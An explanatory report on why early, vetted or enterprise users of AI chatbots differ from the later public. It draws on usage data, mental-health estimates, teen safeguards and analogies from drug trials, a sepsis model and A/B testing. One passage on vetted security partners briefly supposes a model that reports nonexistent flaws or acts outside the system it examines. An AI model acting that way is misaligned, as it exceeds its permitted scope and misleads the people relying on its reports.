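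### Early and late users of the same chatbot

Early users of a chatbot also differ from later ones, even when access requires neither a fee nor programming skill. The March report compared Claude users by how long ago they had signed up. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. AI research and startup fundraising were among the tasks whose users had, on average, signed up earliest, while writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those whose users had signed up most recently.

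Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up. Some of the increase reflects a fall in coursework from 19% to 12%, partly because of winter holidays. Anthropic's June report nonetheless describes a similar shift, from highly technical early adopters to newer users with lower-wage tasks.

The early cohort probably overstates the danger of some harms, such as deleted databases, which can result from software work but not from writing haikus. However, personal use also includes medical questions and emotional support, where the user may be upset and nobody else will check the answer.

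Long-standing users also got better results. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. When it compared people doing the same tasks, the gap shrank to about 3 points, and it came to about 4 after further adjustments for model, country and type of use. (Claude itself judged which conversations were successful, so the measure is only as good as its judgment.)

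Longer-term users may succeed more often because they have learned to use a chatbot well, because the early ones were more skilled to begin with, or because those who got poor answers left. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. The correct explanation hardly matters for a decision about expansion, because a success rate measured among people who have stayed for six months will probably be too high for people who arrive next week.

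The same pattern can mislead a company that opens one country first. Anthropic found that users in poorer countries where few people use Claude were often technical, and that their tasks were sometimes more complex than those in rich countries. A trial in such a country might produce very professional conversations even if the public there later asked about everyday things, such as sports scores, as much as people elsewhere.

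### Enterprises and vetted partners

In an enterprise launch, the developer signs a contract with an organization, which gives accounts to its staff. The developer knows whom to call if something goes wrong, can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and can predict its revenue and load fairly well. Such a launch excludes almost all children, along with anyone who has no employer or whose employer hasn't bought the product.

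An enterprise cohort has one advantage over volunteers in that it can include reluctant users, because the employer decides whether to join. An accounts clerk who dislikes AI and would never have volunteered may have to use it because the finance director bought it. Her mistakes and misunderstandings are useful evidence about reluctant members of the public.

Employees in an enterprise launch will mostly use the model for work, which leaves out much of people's personal use. In Anthropic's June report, about 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations were personal, compared with just under half at weekends. At weekends, people wrote fewer business letters and slide decks and asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Requests for advice about sleep peaked at about 5 a.m. Employees could ask such things from a work account, but many would rather not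 have their employer see them. An enterprise launch would therefore include almost no private conversations of this kind, however many firms take part.

Vetted access narrows the group further, since the developer approves each organization for a particular purpose. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which its partners use to look for security flaws. Attackers could use the same ability to exploit flaws before the owners fix them, so the restriction keeps the model away from attackers and gives defenders a head start, which may be enough to justify it.

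A company that excludes would-be attackers from a launch can't also learn from it how common they are. Suppose that one person in 10,000 among the public would try to use the model for a serious attack, and that vetting keeps out 99% of these people. If 200 partners had 50 users each, the expected number of attackers among those 10,000 users would be 0.01. The company would have a 99% chance of seeing no attack. If attackers were ten times as common among the public, the chance would still be about 90%. A clean record among the partners is thus almost no evidence about what would happen if anyone could sign up.

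Anthropic has added about 150 organizations to the original 50, but that doesn't help much with this problem because they pass through the same kind of vetting. It does help with faults unrelated to the user's intentions. If the model reports flaws that don't exist, or acts outside the system it is supposed to examine, a security team should notice, and four times as many teams will find rarer examples. These faults would probably affect the public too.

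An unfamiliar program might cause more trouble for the public than for a security team. The team is likely to run it on an isolated machine and record what it does, while a hobbyist may run it on the laptop that holds the family's photographs.

The safeguards would probably have to change as well. A partner's legitimate request to find a way into a system looks much like an attacker's, so filters strict enough for the public would obstruct the partners' work. If a developer relaxes the filters for its partners and tightens them for everyone else, the public gets a version the partners haven't tried. The developer then can't learn from the partners' experience how easily a determined attacker would get round the new filters, or how often the filters would refuse a student asking how to secure a home router.

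## Who arrives only after general availability?

ChatGPT had no waitlist, fee or vetting when OpenAI released it as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people had registered by 5 December. Even so, its first users differed greatly from later ones. Some groups were scarce for the first year or two. Others were probably there from the first week but are such a small share of the public that a 1,000-person test could easily miss them.

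### How ChatGPT's users changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks the change from the launch to the summer of 2025. OpenAI has since published figures for July 2024 to September 2026 in a dataset called Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the Signals files.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
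|---|---|---|---|
| Active users with typically feminine names | About 20% in the first few months | 52% in June 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Messages from adults aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% in July 2024 | 30.6% in September 2026 | Rijo |
| Messages from people aged 65 and over | 0.9% in July 2024 | 2.7% in September 2026 | Rijo |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% in June 2024 | 73% in June 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues |
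| Messages unrelated to work, in Signals | 48.4% in July 2024 | 67.8% in September 2026 | Rijo |

OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so Chatterji and colleagues used public lists that link first names to genders to classify about 1.1 million accounts. They left out names that were ambiguous or missing from the lists. This method will misjudge some individuals, but these errors could hardly explain a rise from 20% to 52%.

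The age figures cover only users who gave their age, and they count messages rather than people. If older users each write fewer messages than students do, the 2.7% figure understates older people's share of users.

Chatterji and colleagues divided each country's weekly users by its number of internet users, then grouped the countries by income per person. Between May 2024 and May 2025, growth was disproportionately high in countries with $10,000 to $40,000 per person. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the research, emphasizes that adoption grew over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. But the same gain in percentage points produces a higher growth rate in a country where adoption starts low. If adoption rises from 1% to 3% of internet users, it has tripled. If it rises from 20% to 30%, it has grown by only half, although the increase in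 percentage points is five times as large.

Users' languages have changed along with their locations. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Safeguards may work less well in those languages, so the results of a test among English speakers may not hold for most users.

**Work and personal use.** A language model classified each sampled message as probably part of someone's job or not, using part of the preceding conversation as context. A request to rewrite a complaint to a personnel department would count as work, but a question about whether ice reduces pimples would not. Work messages more than tripled in a year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion.

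The table's last two rows come from datasets that already disagree about earlier months, so they don't form a single series, and the difference between them doesn't show that personal use fell after June 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* found a similar mismatch for information-seeking requests, which made up 24% of use by mid-2025 in the research paper and 18.3% that June in Signals. Both used the same instructions to classify messages but different sampling methods.

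Chatterji and colleagues found that most of the shift away from work came from existing users, although newer users send a higher share of personal messages. Among people who had joined by the middle of 2024, the personal share rose almost exactly as it did among users as a whole.

Changes in how people use a chatbot complicate the usual view of early cohorts, in which the wrong people come first and the right ones come later. Someone who starts by asking for help with a spreadsheet may ask about a divorce two years later, so a company could have recruited a representative group in 2022 and still learned little about personal use.

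### Who is missing from the usage data

Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who said they were under 18. They also left out people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or no longer active. Signals has much the same gaps. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

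Most of these exclusions have good reasons, particularly privacy, but they remove many of the people who matter most for safety. Children are missing unless they gave a false age, as are fraudsters OpenAI caught and people who talked to the chatbot about suicide and then deleted the conversation so that their family wouldn't find it. The data are good evidence that the user base broadened, but they can't show how large these groups are.

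### People in mental crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives three main estimates of how many of its users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies them to a test with 1,000 people and to the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had claimed that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

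| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 1,000 testers | Chance of no such tester | Expected among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 | 22% | 1.2 million |

These calculations assume that the testers resemble ChatGPT's users as a whole. If a company picks employees or security researchers as testers, people in crisis may well be rarer among them, or at least less willing to discuss a crisis with a product their colleagues are monitoring. Some users also show more than one sign, so the three rows overlap and the last column doesn't add up to a total number of people.

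OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, having outside clinicians review them, and using them to detect such conversations. The company calls the results its best current estimates and says they may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates are based on possible signs of distress in text, and nobody diagnosed the users.

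Rare conditions are hard to count because even a small rate of false alarms can produce many of the flagged cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It will flag 0.07% of users, of which 0.04% are real cases and 0.03% are false alarms. Among 800 million users, it would flag 560,000 people, although the true number is 400,000. If the detector instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the same 0.07% would imply a true number of 1.1 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

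If the figures are roughly right, a very large number of vulnerable people depend on how ChatGPT replies. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress, since many people in a group of 800 million will have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. Some may be safer for having talked to one.

A test group can include vulnerable people and still be too small to reveal a bad reply. If a chatbot mishandled the conversations of one in ten users who express suicidal intent, a group of 1,000 testers would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one mishandled conversation in a week. The company would need about 20,000 testers for a 95% chance. Among 800 million users, the same fault would affect 120,000 people a week.

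### People who rely on a chatbot for company

Companionship accounts for a small share of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. At June 2025 volume, though, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies in 2025 on how such use affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of them, a randomized trial, in full. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with three kinds of task (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything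 the participant liked). The final sample was 981 people.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain either change.

The differences between the conditions are more informative. For the same amount of use, people who talked by voice ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Personal topics went with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation. (Voice users also talked for longer, and once researchers adjust for that, the comparison is no longer purely random.)

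People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less and showed more signs of dependence. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minutes, so the trial can't show whether the heavier use or the increased loneliness came first. A bad month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

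In the second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million real conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They concentrated on heavy users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature, who had each ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

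Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across users, or a user survey with a modest response, would hide these people almost completely. Phang and colleagues got 4,076 replies to their user survey, but they warn that people chose whether to answer. They could also show the survey only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

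Neither study could easily reach the people at greatest risk. The trial recruited from a paid online panel and offered $100 for finishing. Participants had to consent, use a special account every day and fill in daily and weekly questionnaires. Someone having a manic episode is unlikely to do all this for a month. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 didn't complete the trial, and they may have differed from those who did.

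The participants also used the chatbot lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot, the kind that plays a friend or partner. Those who had used one ended the trial more dependent on ChatGPT, which suggests a group with more such people would have had worse results. The trial is reasonable evidence about how a few minutes a day affects fairly typical adults, but weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

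### Teenagers

Snapchat's My AI was unusual in having many teenage early users. OpenAI didn't publish its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT until October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI found that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

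The average is reassuring about most teenagers, but the risk probably lies mainly with the few who use ChatGPT for hours. Even 1% of a million teenage users would be 10,000 people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that more than 80% of teenagers with such long sessions had made at least one request related to learning, but we can infer little from one homework question about what else they discussed.

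OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. To know whether the reminder worked, we would need to know how often they do so in similar conversations without one.

Teenagers were using chatbots long before companies introduced safeguards for them. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, alleging that conversations with the companies' chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which limits conversations on sensitive topics and lets parents set controls. It turns on automatically if the account's age information shows, or OpenAI's system estimates, that the user is under 18.

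Estimating a user's age is useful because children can lie about it, but the estimate will sometimes be wrong. A 15-year-old who registers as 19 and writes like an adult may get the adult version. OpenAI's usage data would then also count the teenager as an adult, so the company could miss the error there too.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, tested the new safeguards by setting up more than a dozen accounts and holding conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all and did not reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were working.

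Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and produced no timely alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, though a parent would want one on the first night. A dozen accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but enough to show that they can be delayed. If the alerts do depend on weeks of history, testing them for three days and testing them for a month could lead to opposite conclusions.

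### Older people and people with little technical knowledge

People aged 65 and over tripled their share of ChatGPT messages in about two years, but from a very low level. If they made up 0.9% of a 1,000-person test, the test would include nine of them. If a fault affected one in 20 older users, there would be about a 63% chance that none of those nine would encounter it.

Older people also use the chatbot for different things. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 16% of messages from users aged 66 and over were about work, the lowest share of any age group. A company that tests its chatbot mainly at work will therefore know little about these users.

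In the trial by Fang and colleagues, older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end. This result is exploratory, and it comes mostly from people in early and middle adulthood. The average age was about 40, with a standard deviation of under 12 years, so few participants can have been over 65. The trend can't safely be extended to people of 80, but it is a reason to include some of them in the next trial.

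Technical knowledge is harder to measure. According to Rijo, technical requests, including programming, fell from 13.5% to 4.6% of messages between July 2024 and September 2026. The drop is consistent with a broader public, but programmers have also moved to specialized tools, which the data exclude.

Information about jobs and education is even patchier. Chatterji and colleagues took it from public sources for about 130,000 users, and only about 40,000 had usable occupation data. Office workers are probably more likely than cleaners or retired bus drivers to have a public record of their career. OpenAI therefore knows a fair amount about how engineers and managers use ChatGPT, but less about how people with no professional profile use it.

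### Fraudsters and their victims

A fraudster has little reason to join a small test, where the company may ask for a name and a purpose and has enough time to read suspicious conversations. After general availability, the fraudster can open an account among hundreds of millions and replace it if the company closes it.

Fraud also differs from the harms discussed so far because the victim may never use the product. A pensioner who receives a convincing message from someone posing as her grandson won't appear in a user survey, and she can't press a thumbs-down button on the chatbot conversation that produced it. Even a perfect sample of the chatbot's future users would leave her out, so evidence about her has to come from other sources, such as banks or the police.

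### People who meet AI inside another product

Some people never decide to try a chatbot but find one in a messaging app or search engine they have used for years. Signals doesn't include them, because it covers only ChatGPT's own plans for individuals.

People who arrive only after general availability may use AI less than ChatGPT subscribers do, which lowers their exposure. But they may trust its answers too readily, like the searchers who first saw Google's AI Overviews. When a company adds AI to an existing product, it reaches all of that product's users almost at once, including children, the oldest users and people in crisis, whereas ChatGPT's user base broadened slowly.

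### Would including them earlier have revealed the harm?

The answer depends on how quickly the harm appears. A chatbot can give a dangerous reply to a suicidal person in their first conversation, so finding that fault doesn't take months. Finding it may not require vulnerable testers either, and inviting people in crisis to try an unproven chatbot would be hard to justify.

OpenAI found many such faults using conversations chosen for their difficulty. In October 2025 it tested its new version of GPT-5 and the previous one on more than 1,000 of these conversations in each of three areas. An automated grader judged the replies against OpenAI's guidelines.

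| Area | Acceptable replies, previous version | Acceptable replies, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health concerns | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI picked conversations in which the model was likely to fail, so these scores don't measure how often it succeeds in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the same replies also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But a score of 27% is low enough to reveal a serious weakness, and the previous version was already in public use. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests only then, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch.

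OpenAI drew on real conversations to work out where the risks were, so it couldn't have built quite the same tests in 2022, but it could have built a rougher version. Psychiatrists knew long before ChatGPT how a person with paranoid delusions might talk, and a few of them could have written 100 test conversations with such a person in a week.

Dependence is different because it may take time to develop, though the evidence on how much time is mixed. In the four-week trial, people's dependence after the first week strongly predicted their dependence at the end. Phang and colleagues followed heavy voice users for up to three months and found that emotional signs stayed about the same or declined in most of them but kept increasing in a small group. A longer test would therefore add little for most people, but it might be the only way to find the few who get worse.

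People also tend to use AI products more over time. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that, six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The task count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. A four-week test would miss most of this growth.

A test for slow harms therefore has to be large and long. Suppose one user in 500 becomes seriously dependent within six months, and one in ten of those cases is visible after four weeks. A test with 1,000 people would show, on average, 0.2 cases after four weeks and two after six months. A test with 10,000 people would show, on average, two cases after four weeks and 20 after six months. Two cases could easily be chance, or people who were struggling before they joined, but 20 would give the company reason to investigate.

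Some harms could not have appeared in any early test because the product lacked the relevant feature. Phang and colleagues studied ChatGPT's advanced voice feature, which OpenAI introduced about two years after ChatGPT's launch. People had been using the text version since then, but nobody knew how they would respond to a voice that laughs and hesitates.

One advantage of early users as evidence about slow harms is that they have used the product longest. A company that kept following them could see problems in their third year of use while most of the public was still in its first. However, about 80% of ChatGPT's early users had typically masculine names, and in the trial by Fang and colleagues, women's contact with other people fell more than men's over the four weeks. That finding is exploratory too, but if it holds, ChatGPT's longest record comes mainly from the people who would show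 this effect least.

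## How large has the gap been in fields that measured it?

AI developers rarely publish harm rates for both early and later users, so outsiders usually can't tell how misleading a first group was. Medicine has better records, because researchers can compare the patients in a drug trial with those who take the drug afterwards. Hospitals have also checked a prediction tool on patients its developer never saw, and software researchers have worked out how a test's short length affects which users it includes. Some of the gaps are large, but differences between people explain only part of them.

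### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

Spironolactone, a cheap drug for heart failure, can raise blood potassium enough to disturb the heartbeat and kill. The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) compared it with a placebo in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure. The review *Heart Failure* reports that 46% of the placebo group died, compared with 35% of those on spironolactone, and that the trial ended early, after patients had been followed for an average of two years. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* reports severe high potassium in 14 patients on the drug and 10 on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

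The results came out in 1999, and doctors in Ontario soon prescribed the drug much more often. In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 and over. The table covers those who had recently been in hospital for heart failure and took ACE inhibitors, another heart treatment. The two drugs together can cause dangerously high potassium.

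| Per 1,000 of these patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 there were 560 more admissions than expected (95% confidence interval 285 to 754) and 73 more deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

Admissions rose 4.6-fold, but prescriptions rose 4.4-fold, so the drug may not have become more dangerous for each patient who took it. To compare Ontario with the trial, we need the risk per treated patient. If each extra prescription represents one extra patient, and spironolactone caused all the extra admissions, there were 8.6 extra admissions for every 115 extra patients, or about 7%. In RALES, the drug added four cases among roughly 830 patients, or about 0.5%. On those assumptions, the risk in Ontario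 would be about 15 times as high.

That estimate is very rough. The trial counted cases of severe high potassium, while Juurlink and colleagues counted hospital admissions. The trial also had only four extra cases, so the true excess in a trial of that size could have been anywhere from zero to 14. Even with 14, the risk in Ontario would be about four times as high as in the trial.

Part of the gap came from differences between the patients. In *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a CNGE appraisal for French general practitioners, Denis Pouchain notes that the Ontario patients averaged 78 years old, 13 years older than those in the trial. About 40% had diabetes and 15% took anti-inflammatory drugs, both of which make high potassium more likely. He concludes that many of the Ontario patients would not have qualified for RALES.

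The trial also excluded people with very poor kidney function. *Long-Term Effects of Spironolactone on Kidney Function and Hyperkalemia-Associated Hospitalization* gives an idea of the risk for people with chronic kidney disease. Those who took the drug had 55 admissions for high potassium per 1,000 patients per year, compared with 19 among those who didn't. (Nobody assigned these patients to the drug at random, so other differences may explain some of this.)

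Care differed as well. Stephen Siegel, a cardiologist, told American Medical News (2004) that an academic, controlled environment differs from an ordinary clinic. HCPLive (2006) described research in which only two thirds of patients had their potassium and kidney function tested. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* cites inadequate use of the drug as the cause and reports an American study in which 31% of patients had kidney or potassium readings outside the limits set for RALES. In those cases we can't neatly separate differences in patients from differences in care, since the doctor's decision to prescribe brought the wrong patients in.

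Evidence from Scotland suggests that careful monitoring mattered a good deal, and that ordinary patients can take spironolactone fairly safely when their blood is tested. In *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, Wei, Struthers and colleagues followed everyone in the Tayside region who received the drug between 1994 and 2007. Tom Fahey, one of the researchers, told the University of Dundee that the results were reassuring and that patients outside hospital could benefit from the drug if their kidneys were carefully monitored.

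Juurlink and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths from all causes, but the drug could still have worked outside the trial. The extra patients who took it were only about 115 in every 1,000, so even if it cut their deaths by 30%, total deaths would have fallen by about 3%, which a study like this could easily miss.

An AI pilot resembles RALES in that the company both selects the participants and watches them unusually closely. OpenAI could have people review the images of 400 DALL·E 2 users, but not those of 1.5 million. The rate of harm could therefore rise after an expansion even if the new users were exactly like the old ones. But RALES had written entry criteria, so later researchers could count the patients who fell outside them. Few AI companies describe their first users precisely enough for anyone to do the same.

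### Safety warnings on new drugs

Spironolactone is a single drug, and people still discuss it because something went wrong. For a broader figure, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites 2017 work by Downing and colleagues, which found that about a third of new drugs approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

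A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, however well the participants represent the public. A small chatbot test will probably miss rare problems for the same reason. So we can't conclude that a third of trials had the wrong patients.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a trial lasts. According to the same review, only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, faster approval routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials, and studies have linked faster approval with more safety problems later.

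The share of drugs with a later problem also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved by a fast route between 2011 and 2020 (69%) had some later safety action. That is about twice the one-third figure, but it includes new entries in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label, which most of these drugs had. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had a boxed warning, a public safety notice or a withdrawal for safety reasons.

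Sometimes there is hardly any gap. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies of products already on the market. Of the 22 that measured effectiveness, none had results that differed significantly from those of the earlier trials. The studies had no comparison groups, so they provide weaker evidence about whether the products caused the side effects that patients reported.

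The one-third figure does not indicate how many AI products will turn out to have a serious fault. Rare faults that take effect immediately also appear much sooner in a chatbot than in a drug, because ChatGPT can reach more people in a day than most drugs reach in years.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of medical-records software, released a tool that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Researchers usually summarize the accuracy of such a tool with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1.

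Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert for 18% of hospitalizations. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

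Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the tool as a hospital would, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold affects the number of false alarms but can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The lack of tuning might explain some of the low AUC.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined and timed rather than to differences between Epic's patients and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a stricter definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong,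 but that the company had measured something less useful.

Later work at the same hospitals supports him. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the AUC was 0.87 when researchers counted every score during a patient's stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The tool was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. It did better in Michigan than Epic had claimed when every score was counted, so most of the gap found in 2021 probably came from how accuracy was measured.

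The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compared nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to pick out in people who are already very ill.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so this time outside testing supported the developer's figure. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new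 version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

All four systems had tuned the tool to their own patients first, which may be one reason it did well. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied a lot, with one system needing a score of 14 and another 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

Two other studies of the second version help compare the effects of people and measurement. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, judging the tool first by each patient's highest score and then by its scores from hour to hour. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494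 encounters.

| What varied | Version of the tool | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scores count, by timing | First | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| One score per patient, or scores from hour to hour | Second | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Definition of sepsis | Second | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Health system | Second | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Patients' age (over 69 or under 34) | Second | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The first three rows compare the same or nearly the same patients, measured in different ways. The age row shows a difference between people most clearly, because the researchers used one method for everyone. The health systems row reflects differences in both patients and care. For instance, the tool can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals run that test faster than others.

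An AI company's figures can change just as much when it changes how it counts. If its rate of harm rises after a launch, the company should check whether it is still counting the same thing before it blames the new users. A company could also repeat the first sepsis tool's mistake if it tested a detector of suicidal messages only on conversations its staff had already flagged. Checking against later outcomes is the hardest part to copy, because a chatbot company seldom learns what a user did after a conversation, while a hospital's records usually show who developed sepsis.

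### Frequent users in online experiments

Software companies test many changes with A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a new version and compare them with users who keep the old one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it doesn't make them resemble everyone who will eventually get the new version, because only people who use the product during the test can take part.

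*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a website that has 200 users. Half visit every day, and the others have a 50% chance of visiting each day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up two thirds of the test but half of the population. Their share of the test falls to about 57% after two days and 53% after three.

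Real products also have users who rarely visit. If someone has a probability *p* of using the product on a given day, the chance that they appear in a test of *k* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A daily user is certain to appear in a two-week test, while a person who opens a chatbot about once every two months, perhaps when a child has a fever, has a 21% chance of appearing.

Wang and colleagues worked out how this affects a common measure, the average effect of a change per user per day. People who stay away during a test add nothing to the total effect but should still count as users in the average, so leaving them out makes the average too large. For long tests the error is approximately Δ × f(0) / *k*, where Δ is the true average effect, f(0) is the density of users whose chance of visiting is close to zero, and *k* is the length of the test. Doubling the length of a test therefore only halves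 the error.

They then simulated a 14-day test with 1,000 users in each group, whose daily chances of visiting were spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, one user in 15 would never appear, which should make the estimate about 7% too high. Over 100 runs, the true effect was 0.333 and the average error was 0.022, or about 7%, as predicted. The researchers then estimated the error from how the result changed when they left out a day, and correcting for it removed nearly all of the error.

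In a second simulation, users also reacted more strongly to the feature while it was new. The error rose to 0.037, or 11%, and the correction left about a third of it. The correction was designed to account for missing people, so it couldn't fully remove the novelty effect, which came from the same people changing their behaviour over time.

These percentages come from simulations with invented users. Wang and colleagues say that on real data their corrected estimates came closer to the results of long tests, but they give no figures. In the first simulation, care and supervision are the same for everyone, so it isolates the effect of who turns up.

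A short test can misjudge safety in either direction. It will overstate the number of harmful replies per user if heavy users see more of them simply because they chat more. It will understate the share of users who come to harm if occasional users are more likely to act on a bad answer.

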